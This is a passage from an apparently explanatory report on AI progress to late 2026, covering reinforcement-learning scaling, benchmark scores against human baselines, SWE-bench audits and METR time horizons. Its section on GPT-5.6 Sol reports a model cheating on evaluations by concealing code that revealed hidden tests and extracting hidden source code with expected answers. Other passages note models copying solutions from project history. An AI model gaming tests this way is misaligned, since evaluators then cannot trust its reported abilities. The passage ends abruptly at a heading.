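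The most serious objection to Ord's estimate is that it holds the training recipe fixed. Epoch AI points out that in experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the ScaleRL curve rose more than twice as steeply as the curve for group relative policy optimization, the method DeepSeek used. If OpenAI doubled the slope of its own RL curve, the slope ratio would fall from 2 to 1, and the same gain would take 100 times as much RL instead of 10,000. The ScaleRL experiments used far less compute than o3, so nobody outside OpenAI knows whether so large an improvement is possible at o3's scale. But OpenAI had little reason to make RL more efficient when it was a tiny part of the cost, and had more reason as its share grew.

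The exchange rate also can't hold over every range. If it did, a model from before the last 10,000-fold increase in RL could match the later model's results with 100 times as much thinking time. But Epoch AI notes that RL lets models do some tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference compute. The exchange rate probably describes small differences between models that already reason well, and applies much less to the first appearance of an ability.

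Epoch AI argues that the cost of longer thinking falls quickly. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell by a factor of about 3 in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. At the faster rate, a task that costs \$50,000 when a model first manages it would cost \$500 two years later. Some of that decline may come from smaller models that do better on benchmarks than in real use, but even half the rate would do much to make expensive abilities practical.

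### You's forecast that RL would meet the compute limit

In the same May 2025 article for Epoch AI, You had reached a conclusion like Ord's without the exchange rate. OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1, with 10 times as much training compute, a figure that almost certainly referred to RL compute. If companies kept increasing RL compute tenfold every few months, RL would soon use as much compute as the rest of training. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year. He thought RL might reach that point within a year, and that progress in reasoning might then slow.

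He had little data for the starting point. For DeepSeek's R1 he used an estimate of $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, about 20% of the compute used in pre-training. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about $10^{23}$ for RL, less than 1% of its pre-training compute, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01%. The Nvidia and Microsoft models were first trained on reasoning written by other companies' models, so they probably needed less RL than a frontier model would. The largest training runs of any kind exceeded $10^{26}$ operations. Reaching $10^{26}$ from R1's level would require about 170 times as much compute, which would take 7 to 11 months if RL compute grew tenfold every 3 to 5 months.

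DeepSeek's figures later turned out to be lower than You's estimate. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pre-training compute. Even DeepSeek's reported total of \$294,000 is only about 5.5%. RL therefore started with perhaps five times as much room to grow as You's estimate implied, but at the pace he was considering, that would delay the meeting point by only two to four months.

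You's forecast came with several caveats. Growth might stop earlier if good problems ran short, and the cost of experiments might make reasoning models more expensive than the final training runs suggested. But progress could continue after compute growth slowed if most of it so far had come from better data and algorithms. He thought it very likely that o3 was not the limit.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

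The first half of the forecast is hard to check because the leading American companies reveal little about their RL spending. xAI's chart, published two months after You's forecast, suggests that one company reached the meeting point early. Ord's view of the other companies was an informed guess.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi spent \$2.6 million on RL for its larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and \$0.9 million for the smaller one, MiMo-V2.6-Flash. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, roughly 49 times DeepSeek's 512. The attempts averaged between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens, more than ten times the minimum that Ord assumed for o1's generation.

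Writing the attempts took 43.8% of the larger model's RL cost, updating the model took 43.5%, and grading took the remaining 12.7%. Xiaomi used AI agents to compare attempts, so that those which all passed the tests could still earn different rewards. A growing share of what developers call RL compute may therefore go into better verifiers, which the curves for mathematics problems with a simple answer key don't measure.

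Xiaomi doesn't state what pre-training cost, but its published figures allow an estimate. A common rule is 6 operations per active parameter per token. The larger model has 42 billion active parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens, which gives about $7.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. At You's price for DeepSeek's base model, about \$6 million for $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, pre-training would cost around \$15 million. RL would then cost about 17% as much as pre-training for the larger model and, by the same method, about 10% for the smaller one. Prices and chips have changed, so these shares could easily be wrong by a factor of 2, but they suggest that Xiaomi is still well short of the point where RL costs as much as pre-training. Ten times as much RL would raise the larger model's training cost by a factor of about 2.3, compared with 5.5 if the two already cost the same.

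RL also continued to improve coding scores at this scale. On DeepSWE, a set of software tasks, the larger model's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during RL and the smaller one's from 48.7 to 65.7, with steady gains as spending increased. After \$0.9 million of RL, the smaller model scored well above the larger one's starting score. In total, Xiaomi spent about nine times as much on RL for the larger model as DeepSeek did for R1, but less than 0.3% of the \$1 billion that Todd thought a leading company could spend. This doesn't show whether a richer company has spent that much, but Xiaomi evidently didn't need to in order to improve coding substantially.

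### Progress did not visibly slow

The second half of You's forecast and much of Ord's are about overall progress, and the Epoch Capabilities Index is a convenient way to check them. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so it can keep rising after models have mastered any single test. Its units are arbitrary, but changes in its rate of growth are informative.

*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an Epoch AI analysis of data up to December 2025, found that the best score on the index had grown by around 15 points a year since April 2024. That was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, found growth of about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points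 a year. By this measure, the slowdown that You considered possible by mid-2026 had not appeared.

The steadiness is surprising given how much slower RL compute can grow after reaching the limit. Growth of 10 times every four months is 1,000 times a year, or three factors of ten, while growth of 4 times a year is only 0.6 of a factor. If each factor of ten had continued to produce the same improvement, RL's yearly contribution would have fallen to a fifth once companies reached the limit. Perhaps most companies hadn't reached it, or better training recipes and tasks made each unit of RL compute more effective. Other improvements may also have made up for a smaller contribution from RL.

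The index doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because other things changed besides RL. Companies changed their pre-training, and Meta says Muse Spark's new methods reach the same ability as its predecessor, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Models also think for longer, and developers have improved the software around them. If RL contributed 10 points of the index's 15-point gain one year and 3 the next, while the contribution from everything else rose from 5 points to 12, the index would still gain 15 points in both years.

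The timing of the acceleration is also not clear evidence that RL caused it. The estimated turning point, April 2024, came five months before OpenAI introduced o1. RL could still be the cause if the estimate is off by several months or if companies used similar training before they advertised it. The faster growth could also have begun for other reasons and continued because of RL.

The record fits Ord's forecast somewhat better than a simple prediction of a slowdown. He expected another jump or two beyond GPT-5 before the easy gains ended, and a rise of 17 points is compatible with that. A decisive test would compare versions of one frontier model that differ only in RL compute and have the same thinking time. Xiaomi's curves come close to such a test, but for a single base model and a total spend of \$2.6 million. OpenAI's graph for o1 and o3 covers a 10,000-fold range but stops in April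 2025.

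## Benchmark and contest scores against human performance

The Epoch Capabilities Index compares models with one another but has no human scores, so researchers can't use it to judge whether models have surpassed people. Several of the best-known coding and science benchmarks have no human scores either. The latest figures below come mostly from two developer announcements, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* of September 2026 and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* of November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists newer OpenAI and Google models from later that month, which may already have beaten some of these scores. A dagger (†) marks a score that comes from a developer's report on its own model.

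| Test | Task | Human comparison | Best score in early 2025 | Later score | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix 500 real faults in Python projects | No measured pass rate | 72%† (o3) | 80.9%† (by February 2026) | Unfair tests, and solutions in the training data |
| SWE-bench Pro | Make 731 longer changes to software projects | No measured pass rate | Not yet released | 80.3%† (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | About 30% of tasks broken |
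| LiveCodeBench Pro | Solve 584 contest programming problems | Ratings of Codeforces contestants | Top 5% of contestants (o3-mini) | Top 1.5%, but 0% on hard problems (o4-mini-high, June 2025) | Models could not run their code |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer multiple-choice science questions | About 70%, by people with doctorates in the field | 88%† (o3) | 96.0%† (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Almost no room left at the top |
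| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer specialists' questions in over 100 subjects | None | 27%† with tools (OpenAI's Deep Research) | 74.2%† with tools (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | No human score to compare with |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve 43 research-level mathematics problems | None for this tier | Not yet released | 97.6%† (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Many errors before June 2026 |
| Mathematical Olympiad, 2025 | Prove six results | Gold medal at 35 of 42 points; a few students got 42 | 28 points† at the 2024 olympiad (Google DeepMind) | 35 points (Google DeepMind, OpenAI†) | Only six problems |
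| ICPC world finals, 2025 | Solve 12 programming problems in five hours | 11 of 12, by the best team of three students | Not yet held | 12 of 12† (OpenAI, September 2025) | Unknown computing cost |

### Contests and exams that people also took

AI's clearest win over people came at the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). OpenAI reported that its models solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit, while the best human team solved 11. The finalists are among the strongest student programmers in the world and compete in teams of three that share one computer. The problems were new, so the models could not have memorized the solutions. For short algorithmic problems, this result meets the standard of the best individual and arguably exceeds it, since the human competitors worked in teams. But the margin was only one problem, and the contest doesn't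 test the maintenance, design and negotiation that take up a professional programmer's week.

Three months earlier, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, had reported what looks like the opposite result. The best model they tested without tools solved 53% of medium problems and none of the hard ones. But "hard" here means a difficulty above 3,000 on the Codeforces scale, and more than 99.9% of human contestants can't solve such problems either. On a scale of this kind, a contestant with rating $R$ solves a problem of difficulty $D$ with probability

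$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(D-R)/400}}$$

The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, had a rating of 2,116, which put it in the top 1.5% of contestants. A person with that rating has about a 0.6% chance of solving a problem of difficulty 3,000, so they would probably have scored zero on the hard tier too. In June 2025, the model was well short of the best people but far above the typical contestant.

Olympiad medallists on the team also compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by people with similar ratings. The model made more conceptual mistakes but was relatively good at writing the code. Models did well when they could combine known techniques. On problems that depend on one short insight, such as those in game theory, most models' ratings fell below 1,500.

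*Humanity's Last Code Exam*, also from June 2025, was more favourable to the models. It compared them with the medal thresholds of past contests, and put o4-mini at gold level for an ICPC final and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at silver level for the International Olympiad in Informatics. This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's later result on new problems, because solutions to past contests are easy to find online.

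In mathematics, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the threshold for a gold medal. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its own. Both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit, a big practical advance over AlphaProof, which had needed two to three days per problem a year earlier. Their scores put them level with very good contestants but behind the best, since a few students solved all six problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* notes that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. Because of that gap in difficulty, the contest could hardly have revealed a moderate improvement.

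Scores on GPQA Diamond support "beyond human" if the standard is the typical professional. Astra scores 96%, compared with about 70% for people with doctorates in the subject of each question. But the benchmark tests only existing science, and it can no longer separate the leading models. Six recent models in OpenAI's table score between 92.6% and 96.0%, a difference of about seven questions out of 198. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of how it ranks models, now lists GPQA Diamond as a legacy test.

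### High scores with no human baseline

Specialists wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and the organizers kept only those that leading models of late 2024 had failed, which is partly why early scores were low. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% almost certainly exceeds what any one person could score across more than 100 subjects. But the specialist who wrote each question presumably knew the answer, so the exam can't show that a model is better than a specialist in the relevant field.

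Scores on the exam also depend on the tools a model may use. The software company Vellum gives Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 as 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them. Astra scored 57.2% with tools, although it beat Fable 5.1 on GPQA and FrontierMath. Scientific reasoning evidently involves several abilities, so a single score is not enough to judge a forecast about all of them.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is better evidence for Todd's forecast, because its problems are much closer to research. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says a typical problem in the whole benchmark takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. Astra's 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. No mathematician is a specialist in so many branches, so Astra would very probably beat any individual on this set, though nobody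 has tested that.

Todd's prediction that AI would answer researcher-level mathematics questions seems to have come true about five months before his deadline. FrontierMath scores don't show whether AI has met Barnett's theorem test, because nobody checks a proof. A model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number, so it can score by spotting a pattern in computed examples that a mathematician would still have to prove.

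OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which is another reason for caution. Before the 2026 revision, that part included 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen, the opposite of what one would expect if access had helped. The revision removed seven private problems, so at least 13 unseen ones remain, and Astra missed at most one of them. Claude Fable 5.1, whose developer has no such access, scored 87.8% by OpenAI's count.

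### Correcting FrontierMath

Epoch AI's revision of 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. The early scores, such as the 13% for GPT-5 Pro in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and the 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, come from the flawed set, on which a correct answer could receive no credit. For example, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch AI found a fault in its grader in January 2026 and then gave GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 credit for a problem.

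Part of the apparent improvement from 38% to 97.6% therefore comes from corrections to the benchmark. Models still improved a great deal on the corrected set alone, where Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 83.0% and Astra 97.6%.

### SWE-bench and its two audits

Developers long relied on SWE-bench Verified to measure coding ability. Each task gives a model a description of a fault in one of 12 Python projects and the code from before someone repaired it. Hidden tests then check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works. People repaired all of these faults, but no one has measured how a typical engineer would score working from the same descriptions.

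OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of one particular solution. In 26, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. The other 7 had assorted problems.

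In one task, for example, the model must add support for Python's type hints to a program that draws diagrams of code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a model that solves the problem perfectly and gives its function a different name fails.

If nobody could pass the 82 flawed tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so progress may have slowed because few fair tasks were left to solve. In the 362 tasks the audit didn't cover, the opposite fault, tests so weak that a poor fix passes, would be more likely to go unnoticed.

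Models can also pass an unfair test if they remember the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the Django project, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's chain of thought mentions that Django may have added it around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording for some tasks, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did it from a task's ID alone. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points this contamination adds to the scores.

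OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice in July 2026. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, which span four programming languages according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human supervision classed 200 of the tasks (27.4%) as broken, while human engineers classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. The reviewers found unfair tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions, and tests too weak to detect an incomplete solution.

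OpenAI had a stake in this judgment. Its GPT-5.5 had just scored 58.6%, far behind the 80.3% for Claude Fable 5, according to CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 complete review*, which repeats Anthropic's figures. But an outside programmer who checked the whole set had already reached a similar conclusion in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

Fable 5's score of 80.3% is hard to reconcile with the audit. It amounts to 587 tasks, but even the audit's lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones, so Fable 5 must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Weak tests would explain about 30 of these, since the automated review put 4.1% of the benchmark in that category. For the rest, the model may have guessed the project's conventions, memorized the solution in training or found it during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent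 of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version history.

Even so, broken tasks can't account for the whole improvement. The best score rose by 57 points in eight months, from 23.3% to 80.3%. By the human reviewers' count, going from failing every broken task to passing every one would add at most 34 points, so at least 23 points came from sound tasks. Contamination could explain some of those points, but models almost certainly became much better at this kind of work.

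Neither SWE-bench score supports a claim of coding beyond human ability, because neither has a human score for comparison and the tests don't measure code quality. Scores on other coding benchmarks are also much lower. In the same table of Anthropic's results, Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode Diamond. By November 2026, Fable 5.2 had reached 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0. These scores have no human baseline either, but they show how much apparent coding ability depends on the choice of tasks.

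### Unequal time, tools and cost

Even a measured human baseline depends on the test conditions. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 contest at MIT in which about 40 strong mathematics students and subject experts formed eight teams. They had 4.5 hours for 23 problems from the benchmark's three easier tiers, with internet access but no AI. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and the eight teams combined solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, or 5 of the 23, each of which at least one team also solved.

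A team of five had 4.5 hours for 23 problems, an average of about one person-hour per problem. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, while the model needed 5 to 20 minutes. A longer deadline would therefore probably have raised the human score more than the model's. The teams also didn't have experts in all four of the advanced subjects.

Epoch AI adjusted for the mix of difficulty and suggested a human baseline of 30% to 50% for those three tiers. That range is unreliable, because the same adjustment gives o4-mini 37%, almost twice its actual score of 19% on the full set. The range also doesn't apply to Tier 4, which is much harder.

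Tools can matter as much as time. Zheng and colleagues note that o3 and o4-mini reportedly reached Codeforces ratings above 2,700 with a terminal and web search, while o4-mini-high was rated 2,116 without them. Going from 2,116 to 2,700 raises the chance of solving a problem of difficulty 3,000 from 0.6% to about 15%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* finds that ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems on FrontierMath's easier tiers that no other system solved. It was the only system in the comparison with web search. Whether a tool makes a comparison with humans unfair depends on what the comparison is meant to show, since contestants at the ICPC and the mathematical olympiad can't search the web but mathematicians at work can.

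AI often costs less than human experts. Epoch AI limits its own FrontierMath runs to 1 million tokens per problem, so at Astra's launch price of \$50 per million output tokens, one attempt costs at most \$50, far less than several hours of a mathematician's time. OpenAI may have used more generous settings for its own figure, and it reports each model's best score at any level of effort, which slightly inflates the result. Competing in the ICPC could have been very expensive, and a company that can afford it once for a contest may not be able to offer customers the same performance.

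### Using ordinary office software

*OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026) is a good test of Barnett's prediction that computer-control agents would lag behind reasoning models. Its 108 professional tasks require an agent to carry information between several programs to produce a finished product. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports a median human completion time of about 1.6 hours and lists typical causes of failure, including losing track of constraints and failing to check the result.

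Developers count success in two ways, which can give very different scores. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) explains that full completion gives credit only when the agent meets every requirement, while partial credit averages how much of each task it got right. If every task has ten requirements and an agent meets each one 90% of the time, independently, its partial score is 90%, but it completes only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of the tasks.

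| Model | Version of the test | How success is counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, June 2026 | 2.0 | Full completion | 20.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 2.0, with changed task files | Full completion | 41.7%† |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 2.0, offline tasks only | Partial credit | 72.6%† |
| GPT-6 Astra, in Anthropic's table of November 2026 | 2.1, offline tasks only | Partial credit | 79.5% |
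| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 2.1, offline tasks only | Partial credit | 89.3%† |

The most recent full-completion figure is 41.7%, which Vellum took from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.1. It isn't strictly comparable with the 20.6% at launch because the task files have changed. It may also be too low, because the model scored zero whenever its safeguards intervened. Partial-credit scores also depend on the version, and Astra's is 7 points higher on version 2.1 than on 2.0. Fable 5.2's 89.3% suggests that full completion has risen since September, but calculating the increase would require knowing how its errors are spread across tasks.

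Barnett was right about the order. Astra answered nearly every problem in a set of research-level mathematics in the same month that another leading model failed more than half of a set of office tasks with a median length of 1.6 hours. On short tasks, the lag has largely disappeared. Fable 5 scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a revision of OSWorld. People had scored about 72% on the original, whose 369 tasks are mostly short. Speed is no longer the obstacle on long tasks, since OpenAI estimates that Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on the offline subset. But the agents still can't reliably get every part of a long job right, and an employer who has to find the one wrong figure in a finished spreadsheet may save little time by delegating the work.

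## How long a task AI systems can complete

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposes measuring a model's coding ability by the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where a task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. This measure, called the model's time horizon, has no maximum and uses the same unit as Todd's forecasts.

### Timing people, then testing models

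METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, to do tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If nobody has completed a task, or METR has not asked anyone to try, a researcher estimates its length.

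A model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the predicted success rate on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

If a model has a 50% horizon $h$ of 4 hours and a slope $\beta$ of 1, the curve predicts success on 67% of two-hour tasks, 33% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$, which here is 1 hour. With the same 50% horizon and a slope of 2, the 80% horizon would be 2 hours.

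A 4-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. When GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, it always completed about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

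METR times people who are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day of a job. An engineer who already knew the project would often need less time, so a 4-hour task in METR's suite may take such an engineer much less than 4 hours.

### From one hour to at least sixteen

In January 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and tested many of the models again. These are 50% horizons on the expanded suite:

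| Model | METR first listed it | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Includes the March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | No |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 66 h | Yes |
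| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | Yes |

The correction fixed a mistake in how METR fitted its curves. METR explained in March 2026 that the fitting had penalized steep slopes, which flattened every curve slightly. For a strong model, a flatter curve gives a longer 50% horizon. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and there is little data on longer ones. Its curve reaches 50% at 2 hours with a slope of 2, but at 4 hours with a slope of 1. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the figure for Opus 4.5 could fall as low as 4 hours 16 minutes. Earlier models' horizons changed less, so the uncorrected figures also slightly exaggerate growth.

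Time horizons at an 80% success rate are much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR figures of 25 minutes for GPT-5 and 20 minutes for o3 and Claude Opus 4 on the original task suite. Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes. The suite and the fitting method both changed between the GPT-5 and Mythos Preview measurements, so the sevenfold rise is approximate.

Before the correction, METR estimated that 50% horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Part of this acceleration came from changing the tasks. On the original suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Switching to the new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. That was more than the increase from GPT-5 to OpenAI's next measured model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR estimated at 2 hours 42 minutes on the original suite.

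Doubling the length of a task also adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, each doubling of human time adds roughly the same amount of difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress of 2025 more impressive, because the best models went from about 1 hour to about 5 hours that year, a range in which each doubling makes tasks harder.

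*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 once RL took up a sizeable share of compute, much as Ord and You had argued. The figure for Mythos Preview can't show whether growth is slowing, because "at least 16 hours" fits both a slower trend and a faster one.

### Too few long tasks

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. To locate a model's 50% horizon, researchers need plenty of tasks it usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take 8 hours or more, few take as long as 16, and none takes more than 30. METR measured human times for just 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the expanded suite nearly saturated.

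Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that of 19 software-engineering tasks longer than 8 hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and 4 reliably. She therefore raised her forecast for the length of task AI systems can complete at the end of 2026 from 24 hours to more than 100.

The task lengths are rough estimates. METR calculates that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true length. Because the estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high, which inflates the best models' time horizons. Correcting for this might cut those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%.

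METR's estimates also contain an error in the opposite direction, because METR averages only the successful human times and ignores people who tried a task and failed. Accounting for these failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47% in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the rate of growth seems better established than any single horizon.

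The shape of the curve also affects the horizon. METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve dropped more steeply without the failures on very easy tasks. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. In a separate check, METR left out the tasks it had published, and the 50% horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes.

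### How cheating changed one model's horizon

The longest figures can be very unreliable, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR tested the model in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

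| How METR treats detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (the standard method) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count it as success | Over 270 h | Not given |

METR considers none of these measurements robust. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR concluded, partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI provided, that the model was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks.

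### AI research engineering

Todd based his prediction about AI engineering on METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as fine-tuning GPT-2 or speeding up a program that runs on an AI chip. Human experts overtook the models on it when both had more time.

Each problem comes with working code to improve. A score of 0 matches the performance of that code, and a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. Epoch AI reports that the best average score rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 by the end of 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average. The 2025 figure may understate what AI could do by then, because the comparison didn't include Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2.

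But the 1.13 average covers only five of the seven problems, and an average can hide failures. A model that scored 2.0 on one problem and 0.91 on each of the other four would average about 1.13. Comparison with a fixed baseline also doesn't show whether experts would still overtake a model in a longer contest.

Later results suggest more consistent ability. METR's time-horizon suite includes five of the RE-Bench problems, scored as pass or fail. On the four that Opus 4.5 did not always pass, its success rates ranged from 0% to 50%. Opus 4.6 passed three of those four every time and the other 86% of the time. The problems are public, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

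RE-Bench tasks are favourable to AI. Epoch AI describes them as clean, with good feedback and few things going on at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A model that scores well on RE-Bench can improve a program when someone has specified how to measure improvement, but it may not be able to decide what is worth improving.

### Months of work on software that is easy to check

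In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that METR's suite greatly understates what models can do on one kind of software engineering (SWE) task. A model can check its results on these tasks quickly and cheaply, and the tasks need only ideas that are already on the internet. A typical example is writing a replacement for an existing program, since the model can check its output against the original's.

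He estimates that the 50% horizon on such tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, and thinks well over 100 times is plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about 4. With Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, a factor of 20 gives 240 hours, or six working weeks. His range for publicly available models in March 2026 was from a month to several years, provided the model's budget was about what a person would cost. He thought the 90% horizon was far shorter.

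Greenblatt attributes the gap to checks that are easy to run, which help during both training and use. Developers use them as verifiers in RL. When the finished model works on a task, it can write its own tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat this for as long as its budget lasts. Most mistakes then take time to fix but don't ruin the project.

A simple calculation shows how much the second use of checks can matter. Suppose a project has 200 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. Without checks, it completes the project correctly about once in 29,000 attempts. If its tests catch every mistake and it can try each step up to four times, it succeeds more than 99% of the time. If the tests miss one mistake in ten, its success rate drops to about 35%, even with unlimited retries. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which real ones aren't, but it shows why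 a model that might complete months of work with good tests could fail within days without them.

This also explains why success in RL doesn't guarantee a long horizon, since a developer may have a hidden answer key that the model can't use while it works. Greenblatt thinks that losing the ability to check its own work shortens a model's horizon more than the further step to tasks that even the developer finds hard to check. He estimates that horizons are 2 to 3 times shorter on ordinary internal tasks at AI companies than on METR's suite. If both of his estimates are right, a model's horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on the most checkable software than on a typical task at an AI company.

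### What his trials can establish

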